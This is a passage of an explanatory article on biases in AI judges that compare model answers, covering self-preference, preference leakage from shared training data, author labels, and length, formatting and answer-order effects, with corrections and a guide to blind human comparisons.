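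After training, the models recognised their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers asked which summary was better, the models that had improved more at recognition also favoured their own summaries more. Training on articles from one dataset had the same effect on articles from another. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels. Those copies followed the same trend, with stronger self-preference in those that recognised their own summaries better.

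The same pattern could have appeared if the training had improved the models' summaries, making them both easier to recognise and more deserving of a win. The researchers checked this by comparing summaries written before and after the training. On average, judges slightly preferred the earlier ones.

Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in pairwise choices generally, and it rewarded them for picking their own summary whenever two appeared side by side. A model could then do the same when asked which summary is better, which would raise its self-preference score without showing that recognition affects ordinary judging. The study also had no human ratings of the summaries, and Roytburg and colleagues criticise early tests of this kind for mixing self-preference with differences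 in quality.

Pombal and colleagues studied self-recognition without retraining any models. They asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each answer, then split the judge's own answers into those it identified as its own and those it didn't.

| Task | Own answers in the lowest-perplexity group | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers the judge did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
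| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

*Ratios of overlooked failures; 1 means no self-preference.*

On code, judges were much more lenient towards answers they recognised and stricter than usual with those they didn't. This is the clearest evidence for self-recognition, but cause and effect could be reversed. When authorship is unclear, a judge may be more likely to label code as its own if the code looks correct. It would then overlook failures in that code even if recognition had no influence on its verdict. The answers a judge recognises may also be the ones it finds most predictable, and the comparison between recognised and unrecognised answers doesn't control for perplexity.

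Changing the text is a more direct test. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng replaced a few words in the answers with synonyms, and the judges' self-preference fell. But an unexpected synonym makes an answer less predictable as well as harder to recognise, so this result also fits the familiarity explanation. Paraphrasing the answers to remove all stylistic cues could bring the self-preference back, which suggests that judges respond to content as well as wording.

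Self-recognition is also a less natural explanation for same-family preference. The judges in the panel study never saw their own answers, so each would have had to mistake a related model's answers for its own or recognise something the whole family shares.

### Shared training data

Companies often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. If the existing model later judges the new one, it may reward habits that the new model learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. They describe three ways in which the model that wrote the training data can be related to the judge:

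- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, either through further training of the same model or through training on its answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Their main experiment tests the case where the judge is the same model that wrote the training answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not been trained as assistants, to reduce the risk that other models' answers had already shaped them. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared pairs of the trained models on their answers to two sets of general questions.

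The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate the two judges give that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the score, which is the mean of the two results, is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, a score of 20% means the judges' win rates differ by 20 points.

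| Two judges compared | Average score with Mistral 7B students | Average score with Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Four of the six averages are large, and all four involve Gemini. The other two, between GPT-4o and Llama, show almost no effect. The score measures only the disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is responsible. Gemini might favour its own students unusually strongly, or GPT-4o and Llama might have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. Human verdicts on the same pairs of answers would help to separate these possibilities, but the main experiment didn't include them, to avoid the noise in human labels.

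Further tests support a role for training data. Li and colleagues mixed the synthetic answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models, and the score rose with the share of answers that came from the judge. The effect was stronger when the judge was more closely related to the model that generated the data. The smallest student models had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly surface features that recur often, such as format, so their answers would resemble the judge's in form but have little of the substance.

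Judges had difficulty recognising their students' answers, so self-recognition doesn't seem necessary for this kind of favouritism. Evaluators will find it hard to check commercial models for preference leakage, because companies rarely disclose the training data.

Training can also change a judge's preferences. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, LessWrong, November 2026) describes a small experiment with models trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. But judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family, and sharing a family didn't help a judge recognise the character of the model that wrote a story. This is limited evidence from one kind of writing, but it suggests that two judges can develop different preferences without either strongly favouring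 models like itself.

### Stated authorship

Some prompts include the name of the answer's author. To test the effect of this information on its own, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models select story ideas instead of writing text. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 one-sentence ideas for events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked 20 as useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, using a seven-point scale.

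When the selections had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and for how strictly each judge scored. After they also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.181 points with those two judges included, but self-preference was also not significant in another analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them.

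They then paired each of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge scored each selection again, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whichever model had made the selection. The true source made no significant difference.

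All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the rest. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but by less for its "own" selections.

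A follow-up with 90 research proposals found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

Other labelling experiments have had mixed results. In the 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label on one dataset, even when the labels were swapped. On the other dataset, swapping made no clear difference. When Ansari and colleagues added model names to medical answers, the judges' bias fell slightly. A name may affect a judge differently from the words "your own", because the judge must first recognise the name as its own. A name's reputation may also affect scores. Chae and colleagues avoided names because, in an experiment they cite, the label "Claude" raised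 scores from several companies' judges.

Author labels cannot explain a judge's bias in a blind comparison, because the judge sees none. They matter more when developers ask a model to review and improve its own draft, since the prompt may say who wrote it.

Chae and colleagues also treat their unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model had typical choices, and a simple classifier could identify with 50.7% accuracy which of the ten models had made a selection. They argue that a judge's own selections should therefore have seemed familiar to it, yet judges didn't favour their own. But every selection used sentences from the same pool, in shuffled order. A judge may be likely to choose a sentence without finding its wording especially predictable, so the result is weak evidence about whether judges reward low perplexity in ordinary answers.

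### How the causes could combine, and how to separate them

Some of these explanations may describe different steps in the same process. If a company trains a new model on an older model's answers, the new model picks up the older one's wording and formatting. When the older model then judges the new model's answers, it finds them easy to predict and may also mistake them for its own. Training data would be the original cause of the bias, and it would affect the verdict through familiarity or recognition, so it wouldn't make sense to assign each a separate percentage of the bias.

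Awuni and colleagues propose varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Researchers could reword one correct answer several times without changing the facts. People who don't know the purpose of the test would compare the versions, and the researchers would keep only the ones people considered equally good. They would then look for pairs in which version 1 is more predictable to a Qwen judge and version 2 is more predictable to a Gemma judge.

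If familiarity drives the verdicts, Qwen should choose version 1 and Gemma version 2. A preference shared by both judges, such as for shorter sentences, would push them towards the same version. Using two judges that should choose differently also avoids a problem with synonyms, which can make an answer less predictable to every judge.

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them. To test this, researchers could compare those answers with other models' answers that are equally good and equally predictable to the judge. If the judge still favours its own, predictability doesn't fully explain the preference. If it does so only when it can identify the answers as its own, recognition becomes a more likely explanation. Labelling the same answers with true and false author names would show how much the stated author affects the judge's choice, separately from the text.

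Testing the effect of training data requires an experiment like that of Li and colleagues, in which researchers control what each student model learns. They could compare answers of equal quality and predictability from two students, only one of which learned from the judge. If the judge favoured its own student only when that student's answers were more predictable, this would support the idea that training causes bias by making the student's answers more familiar to the judge. If it still favoured its student when predictability was equal, something else the student learned must matter, such as which points to include or how to order them.

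All of these tests rely on people to establish that two answers are equally good. A few tied verdicts aren't enough, because raters can miss small differences in quality, and a judge that detected a real difference would then look biased.

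## Preferences for length, formatting and answer order

A judge can also favour an answer because it is longer, has more headings and bullet points, or comes first in the prompt, whichever model wrote it. Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing AI judges lists all three tendencies, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

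A judge's preference for length or formatting shifts a win rate only if the two systems differ in length or formatting. A preference for long answers helps a system on almost every prompt if its answers are nearly always longer, but changes few verdicts and favours neither system consistently if both write answers of about the same length. Answer order is easier to deal with because the evaluator chooses it and can show each system's answer first equally often.

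### When a preference for style is a bias

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a judge biased if it gives systematically different scores to two inputs that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning. By that definition, a judge is biased if it prefers a numbered recipe to the same recipe in one long paragraph. But most cooks would also prefer the numbered version, so a judge that ignored the formatting would predict their choices badly.

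If the aim is to estimate what people would choose, a judge's style bias is the difference between its preference for a style and theirs. Suppose people choose the formatted version of an answer in 60% of pairs with identical content. A judge that chooses it in 90% has a style bias of 30 percentage points, and one that chooses it in 60% has none. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose it in 50%, which is 10 points off in the other direction.

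The statistical model of Maia Polo and colleagues builds in this definition. In simplified form, for a single feature such as length,

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The human score measures how strongly people lean towards one answer, including any preference for its length. So γ is only the judge's extra reward for length. Suppose people lean towards the longer answer by 0.4, which the S-shaped function σ turns into a 60% chance of choosing it. If β is 1 and the judge adds another 0.5 for length, its score is 0.9 and its chance of choosing the longer answer is 71%. To fit the model, the researchers extract the judge's probability for each verdict and convert it into a score. They then estimate how much to adjust the scores for length and other features to predict human verdicts. If γ for a feature is clearly different from zero, the judge and people treat that feature differently.

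### Length

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from 2023, uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The developers at first didn't correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because the people in their data had a similar preference. But once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, a system could climb it by writing more. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

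Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction. They estimated what each system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

chance that the system wins = σ(model term + φ × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + instruction term)

The model term measures the system's quality relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight of length in this system's results. Because tanh is steep near zero and then flattens out, a few extra sentences matter more when the answers are similar in length than when one is already far longer.

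Suppose the system and the baseline are equally good, so the other two terms are zero, and φ is 0.8. If the system's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.61 and the system's chance of winning is 65%. At three standard deviations, the chance rises only to 69%. The correction sets the length term to zero, which makes the chance 50% in both cases. The corrected win rate is the average of these adjusted chances over all 805 instructions.

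The correction made win rates much less sensitive to instructions about length:

| System | Raw win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Corrected win rate: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |

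It also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight. Dubois and colleagues compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's for 38 systems. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

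Setting the length term to zero removes the judge's whole preference for length, including any part that people share. The correction could therefore have moved the ranking away from people's votes. The higher correlation suggests that length counted for more in the raw ranking than in Arena votes, either because the judge favored it more than voters did or because some developers had tuned their systems to the judge.

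The regression also can't separate the effects of padding and useful detail. If a system's longer answers are better because they cover more, the regression may attribute the improvement to length, and removing the length term will lower a deserved win rate. The correction can also raise a win rate too much. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, the regression attributed the poor results to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore limited how large φ could become, which brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%.

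*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that each system must also have written both long and short answers. If all of a system's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the data don't show how it performs at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. A possible remedy is to prompt such a system for shorter answers and add them to the data.

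Chatbot Arena's operators make a matching adjustment to human votes, called style control. The Arena ranking comes from a regression that estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. With style control, the regression also includes the two answers' differences in length, headings, lists and bold text, and the ranking uses only the strength estimates. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how people would vote if the answers were similar in style, which can differ from how they did vote. An evaluator who compares a judge with the Arena should adjust both sets of verdicts or neither. Otherwise, a difference caused by the adjustment could look like a disagreement between the judge and people.

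#### Which way judges lean

GPT-4 favors long answers, but not every AI judge does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then a version that elaborated on it without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter. If ties count as half a win, a score of *b* gives the longer answers a win rate of (1 + *b*) ÷ 2.

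| Judge | Length score, simple prompt | Win rate of the longer answers | Length score, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | +0.06 |

With the simple prompt, three judges favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones. Claude's lean is a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless most of its verdicts were ties. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance.

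The direction of a judge's length preference also depends on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict, all five scores were positive, and GPT-4o's rose by 0.30. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a preference measured under one prompt will hold under another.

To check whether the judges preferred longer answers when the extra length added content, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their original length and paired each with its full version. With the simple prompt, the judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of pairs. Claude and GPT-4o therefore preferred longer answers when the extra length added content, but not when it was filler. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred them in both cases.

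Soumik assumed that the elaborated answers were no better than the short ones, and people didn't rate those pairs. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with people in *PRIMEAPE*. Fifteen annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, choosing A, B or a tie on overall quality and on four narrower criteria, such as truthfulness. Twelve AI judges then compared the same pairs in both orders. Ten of them favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did, although the size of the effect varied with language and criterion.

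In those data, a preference for length would help different companies in different languages. Llama wrote the longest English answers, averaging 320 words to GPT's 200. GPT wrote the longest answers in all six other languages, and in Norwegian it averaged 395 words to Claude's 137. The model versions also differed between English and the other languages. Even so, an evaluator who measured the effect of length on the English results and applied it to the Norwegian ones would adjust the wrong system's win rate.

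### Formatting

Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks and hashes to mark bold text, bullet points and headings. Soumik gave the five judges 50 pairs in which one answer used Markdown and the other presented the same content as plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose.

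Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama, which had a slightly larger score for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for formatting, which means the Markdown version would have an 88% win rate against the same content in prose. Flash scored +0.72, Claude +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

The scores varied with the topic. On maths questions, Claude and Gemini Pro picked the Markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference, and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each of these figures comes from only 20 verdicts. Headings and lists help a reader follow a calculation but can spoil a story, so some of the preference may reflect real differences in readability.

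Soumik tested that possibility on 30 of the pairs. Two people, one of them Soumik, saw the answers in random order, with the Markdown displayed as formatted text, and chose the one they would prefer to read and use. One picked the Markdown version in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, an average of 57%. Unlike Soumik's own comparison, the judges' figures below count a tie as half a choice for each version.

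| Judge | Share choosing Markdown on the 30 pairs | Difference from the two people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +27 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 0 |

By the definition above, all five judges except GPT-4o have a style bias. Counting ties matters most for Llama. It chose Markdown in 73% of pairs, only 17 points more than the people did, but it chose prose in just one pair and called the rest ties.

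The human evidence is limited to two people, who agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points either way, which accounts for the small number of verdicts but not for how much readers in general differ. If most readers liked Markdown as much as the keener of the two, the gaps would shrink by about 7 points. If readers strongly preferred Markdown, some of the gaps could disappear. People also saw bold text and bullet points, while a judge receives the Markdown symbols themselves.

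Prompting only partly reduced the preference. Asking for step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. When Soumik combined that request with a scoring rubric and ran the pairs in both orders, Claude's score rose to 0.73. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. This removes the bias, but also any benefit readers would have got from a well-chosen table or list.

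#### Finding biases from disagreements with people

Most tests for style bias start from a preset list of features that might sway AI judges. *Auditing the Judge*, released in November 2026 by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University in South Korea, instead identifies such features from cases in which people and AI judges preferred different answers. A feature that people and judges like equally would produce few such cases, so this method focuses on where judges' preferences differ from people's.

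According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a news article on the preprint, the researchers drew on 1,830 unanimous disagreements from five public datasets. Some of the resulting features, such as a focus on implementation, would probably not be on a standard list.

To measure how strongly each feature affects verdicts, the researchers turned to cases in which the judge and people had agreed. They rewrote answers to add the feature and counted how often the judge changed its mind:

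| Feature added to the answer | Average share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases when answers were turned into comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changing an answer's length changed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. A regression that estimates and subtracts these effects corrected about 31.8% of the changes caused by bias, without retraining the judges.

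These percentages don't measure style bias in the sense used above. People had agreed with the judge about the original answers, but some might have changed their minds after the rewrite too. Judges also change some verdicts when they reread the same pair, so random error may account for part of each figure, especially the two lowest.

In Soumik's tests, by contrast, GPT-4o was nearly neutral about both Markdown and length. Soumik changed only the layout and kept the content the same, whereas turning an answer into a comprehensive list may also make it look more complete. Soumik's length score can also miss preferences that cancel out. A judge that prefers the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter in the other half scores zero, even if length decided every verdict. The share of changed verdicts would still be high for that judge.

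### Answer order

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines position bias as a tendency to favour answers in certain positions within the prompt. Unlike length and formatting, the order of the answers is set by the evaluator. The usual safeguard is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties and gives neither system an advantage.

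The swap also measures the judge's reliability. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different winner when the answers change places. Random errors cause some reversals even without position bias, but they can't push the rate above 50% on their own.

#### Why random errors can't reverse more than half the verdicts

Consider two extreme judges, neither of which declares ties. The first responds only to content, with some random error. It picks X with probability *p* in each run, wherever X appears, and an accident in one run has no effect on the other. The second ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. The two runs can turn out in four ways:

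| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Recorded result | Probability, content with random error | Probability, position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X wins | *p*² | *q*(1 − *q*) |
| Y | Y | Y wins | (1 − *p*)² | *q*(1 − *q*) |
| X | Y | Tie (first answer both times) | *p*(1 − *p*) | *q*² |
| Y | X | Tie (second answer both times) | *p*(1 − *p*) | (1 − *q*)² |

Adding the two tied rows gives the reversal rates. For the judge that responds to content, the rate is

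2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)²

A square can't be negative, so this is never more than one half. It equals one half only when *p* is 0.5, meaning the judge picks at random. The limit still holds if some pairs are harder than others, because the overall rate is an average of rates that are each at most one half. If a judge tends to repeat its mistakes in both runs, it will reverse even less often.

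For the judge that follows position, the rate is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)²

This rate is never less than 50%, and it rises to 100% if the judge always picks the same position. A reversal rate clearly above 50% therefore means that the order of the answers is affecting the verdicts.

#### The four-family panel

In the panel of openly available models described earlier, Awuni and colleagues found an overall reversal rate of 55.4%, which is above the limit. The judges differed widely. Qwen changed its winner on 42.1% of its pairs, Llama on 47.3%, Yi on 53.4% and Gemma on 78.8%. Without Gemma, the average would be 47.6%.

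If Gemma ignored content completely, the position formula would give a reversal rate of 78.8% when *q* is about 0.88 or about 0.12. The rate alone doesn't show which value is right, because a preference for the first answer causes as many reversals as an equally strong preference for the second. But across all four judges, 77.8% of verdicts went to the first answer, so 0.88 is more likely. If Gemma did ignore content, its verdict in a single run would mostly depend on which answer the evaluator had put first.

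Yi's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.63, but the rate is only 3.4 points above the limit. With 1,164 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and somewhat larger in practice because six pairs share each prompt. So the evidence against Yi is much weaker than the evidence against Gemma.

A reversal rate below 50% doesn't rule out position bias in Llama or Qwen. Suppose a judge gives the same correct verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs, where the difference in quality is obvious, and picks whichever answer comes first on the remaining 40%. Its reversal rate is only 40%, even though position decides every close comparison.

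Comparing the two kinds of reversal in the table is a better test for such judges. With random error alone, a judge should pick the answer shown first both times about as often as it picks the answer shown second both times, because both have probability *p*(1 − *p*). If the judge picks the answer shown first in nearly all the reversals, it has a position bias even when its reversal rate is low.

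Gemma's rate is high for a 2024 model, and other judges have done better. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, and none had a position score above 0.04. But a tie is an easy choice when the answers are identical, and the judges were less consistent on real pairs. When Soumik swapped the order of 400 pairs from MT-Bench and recorded disagreements between the two runs as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% of its verdicts, and Gemini Pro's from 3% to 14%. Some of those extra ties may come from random error. Mikhailov and colleagues still found a preference for the first position among the newer judges they tested.

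Answer order may affect human judgments too. When the annotators in that study preferred one answer, they chose A over B in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. That could be a human position bias, or A may have been the better answer more often.

#### What the swap loses

If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, recording a tie treats the judge as having no preference between them. This is correct for a judge that responds only to position. But many judges probably respond to both content and position, and a judge may prefer one answer too weakly to overcome the effect of the order.

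Suppose that, on content alone, a judge would prefer X in 70 of 100 pairs and Y in the other 30, but in half of each group it picks whichever answer comes first. When the judge sees each pair in both orders, its verdict reverses on those 50 pairs, which count as ties. X has 35 wins and Y has 15. With each tie counted as half a win, X's win rate is 60% instead of 70%. If the judge's content preferences split the same way in reversed and consistent pairs, a reversal rate of *r* multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − *r*. At Gemma's reversal rate, a 70% preference would appear as a win rate of about 54%.

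Judging each pair once in a random order wouldn't recover the lost preference. X would win about half of the 50 order-dependent pairs by appearing first, so its expected win rate would still be 60%. Judging each pair in both orders removes the random variation from order assignment and lets the evaluator count how many verdicts depended on the order.

The same loss affects measurements of other biases. In the panel, a reversed pair adds nothing to the measured same-family preference, even if the judge leaned towards its own family. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders, the lift from a judge of the same family rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because dropping the reversed pairs changes the mix of comparisons and gives more weight to Qwen, which had many more stable verdicts than Gemma.

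Position bias can also be mistaken for family bias. A panel made up only of Gemma judges reached a different result from the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons. A judge that chooses mostly by answer position would disagree with the others just as often without favouring any family, so this rate alone doesn't establish extreme favouritism.

Swapping had another drawback in Soumik's results on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. It lowered every judge's agreement with the correct verdicts, with drops ranging from 1.5 points for Gemini Flash to 11.1 points for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, swapping raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

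Much of this contrast comes from the scoring. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so Soumik's scoring counts every tie as wrong, even though the judge picked the better answer in one of the two orders. If a tie earned half a point, as it does in a win rate, swapping would not lower the score on average. The lower score matters if the evaluator needs a definite winner, for example to choose which of two answers to keep.

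Evaluators can keep some of the lost information by recording the judge's confidence. AlpacaEval's judge reports a probability for each answer as well as a winner. Suppose a judge gives X a 95% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so the usual rule would record a tie. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives X a 67.5% chance, because the judge favoured X strongly in the first run and Y only slightly in the second.

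## Setting up a blind human comparison with three verdicts

To find out whether a judge favours its own model family or a particular style more than people do, an evaluator needs people's choices on the same pairs of answers. In a blind comparison, people choose between two answers without knowing which system wrote which. Each rater gives one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or the two tie. The evaluator should fix the rules for ties, careless raters and disagreements before seeing any votes, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the rules that give the expected result.

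### Choosing the pairs

The evaluator first decides which bias to test, because different biases require different pairs of answers. Testing for style bias requires pairs that differ in length or formatting. Testing whether a Qwen judge favours Qwen requires some pairs with one Qwen answer and some with none. The pairs without Qwen show whether the judge overrates long answers regardless of which model wrote them, which the evaluator could otherwise mistake for same-family preference.

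In the four-family panel, Awuni and colleagues spread 400 human-rated items across all six pairings of the families. Each family appears in three of the six pairings, so an even split would give about 200 items with a Qwen answer and 200 without.

The judge must have scored every pair in the sample, but its verdicts shouldn't affect which pairs the evaluator picks. An evaluator who checked only the pairs where the judge chose the answer from its own model family would count the undeserved wins but miss any undeserved losses that offset them.

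The sample also has to be large enough to detect a gap between the judge's win rate and people's. If there are no ties, and the judge and people name different winners on 20% of pairs, an evaluator can measure that gap to within about 6 points with 200 pairs and about 3 points with 800. With 200 pairs, the evaluator would miss a true gap of 6.7 points, the size of the panel's same-family lift, more than 40% of the time.

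### Hiding the source

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) includes the instructions for a comparison of three versions of a model. Raters received three files of 150 answer pairs, one for each pairing of the versions. They saw the answers only as A and B, and the researchers assigned the labels at random in each row. With fixed labels, a rater who noticed after twenty rows that A was usually better might start choosing A without reading closely.

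Randomising which system's answer appears first keeps a rater's tendency to favour the first answer from helping the same system every time, though it doesn't remove the tendency. An AI judge can assess each pair in both orders because it keeps no memory of the first run. Human raters would remember the pair, so the evaluator has to vary the order between raters instead. Recording the order lets the evaluator check later whether raters favoured one side.

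Raters should also see what the judge saw. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* reminded its raters to expand spreadsheet cells that cut off long answers. A rater who missed the end of an answer could disagree with the judge just because of that. The raters also saw raw Markdown symbols and had to ignore them. That makes sense when comparing content, but it wouldn't work in a test for formatting bias, which has to measure how much people like the formatting.

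Some raters may guess the source from an answer's style even when the names are removed. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from a question-and-answer website, in random order and without labels. The same page asked them which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The researchers told them to treat the questions separately, but someone who has just decided that an answer looks machine-written may like it less. To check whether the blinding worked, it is safer to ask raters to guess the source after their last verdict.

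### What a tie can mean

A rater may decline to name a winner for at least four reasons:

| Reason | What it says about the answers | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both are acceptable and neither is better | Tie |
| Both bad | Neither is acceptable and neither is better | Tie, with a separate count |
| Cannot decide | The rater is unsure, or lacks information | Ask another rater |
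| Not competent to judge | Nothing | Missing vote; ask a qualified rater |

If all four go into one tie category, the evaluator can't separate them later. A developer choosing between two systems could use either one if most of the ties are "equally good", and perhaps neither if most are "both bad". Counting "both bad" separately also helps to test the judge. When both answers are wrong, a judge may still pick one because it is longer or comes from the judge's own model family, and the evaluator can check the "both bad" pairs for this.

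The last two reasons aren't evidence of equal quality. Suppose raters prefer X in 48 of 100 pairs and Y in 24, call 12 equally good, and can't assess the other 16 because they involve medical questions. If all 28 undecided pairs count as ties, X's win rate is 62%. Without the medical questions, it is 64%. The difference is small, but if the medical questions count as ties, a judge that picks a winner on all 16 would appear to disagree with the raters 16 times, even though they had expressed no opinion. Leaving those questions out also has a drawback, because the win rate then doesn't cover medicine.

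Earlier protocols often merged these categories. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties, along with pairs where the two models received equal votes. But an even split can mean raters had strong and opposite preferences. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, reserved "both are equal" for cases where a rater couldn't analyse the answers or both were "blunders or garbage". If both answers were good, raters had to pick the better one, so a tie almost never meant that two answers were equally good.

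*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* kept "Tie" and "Both Fail" separate. An evaluator can keep this distinction and still have three verdicts to compare with the judge's by asking raters to choose A, B or a tie, then give a reason for any tie. A separate button lets raters skip a pair.

### How the wording changes the tie rate

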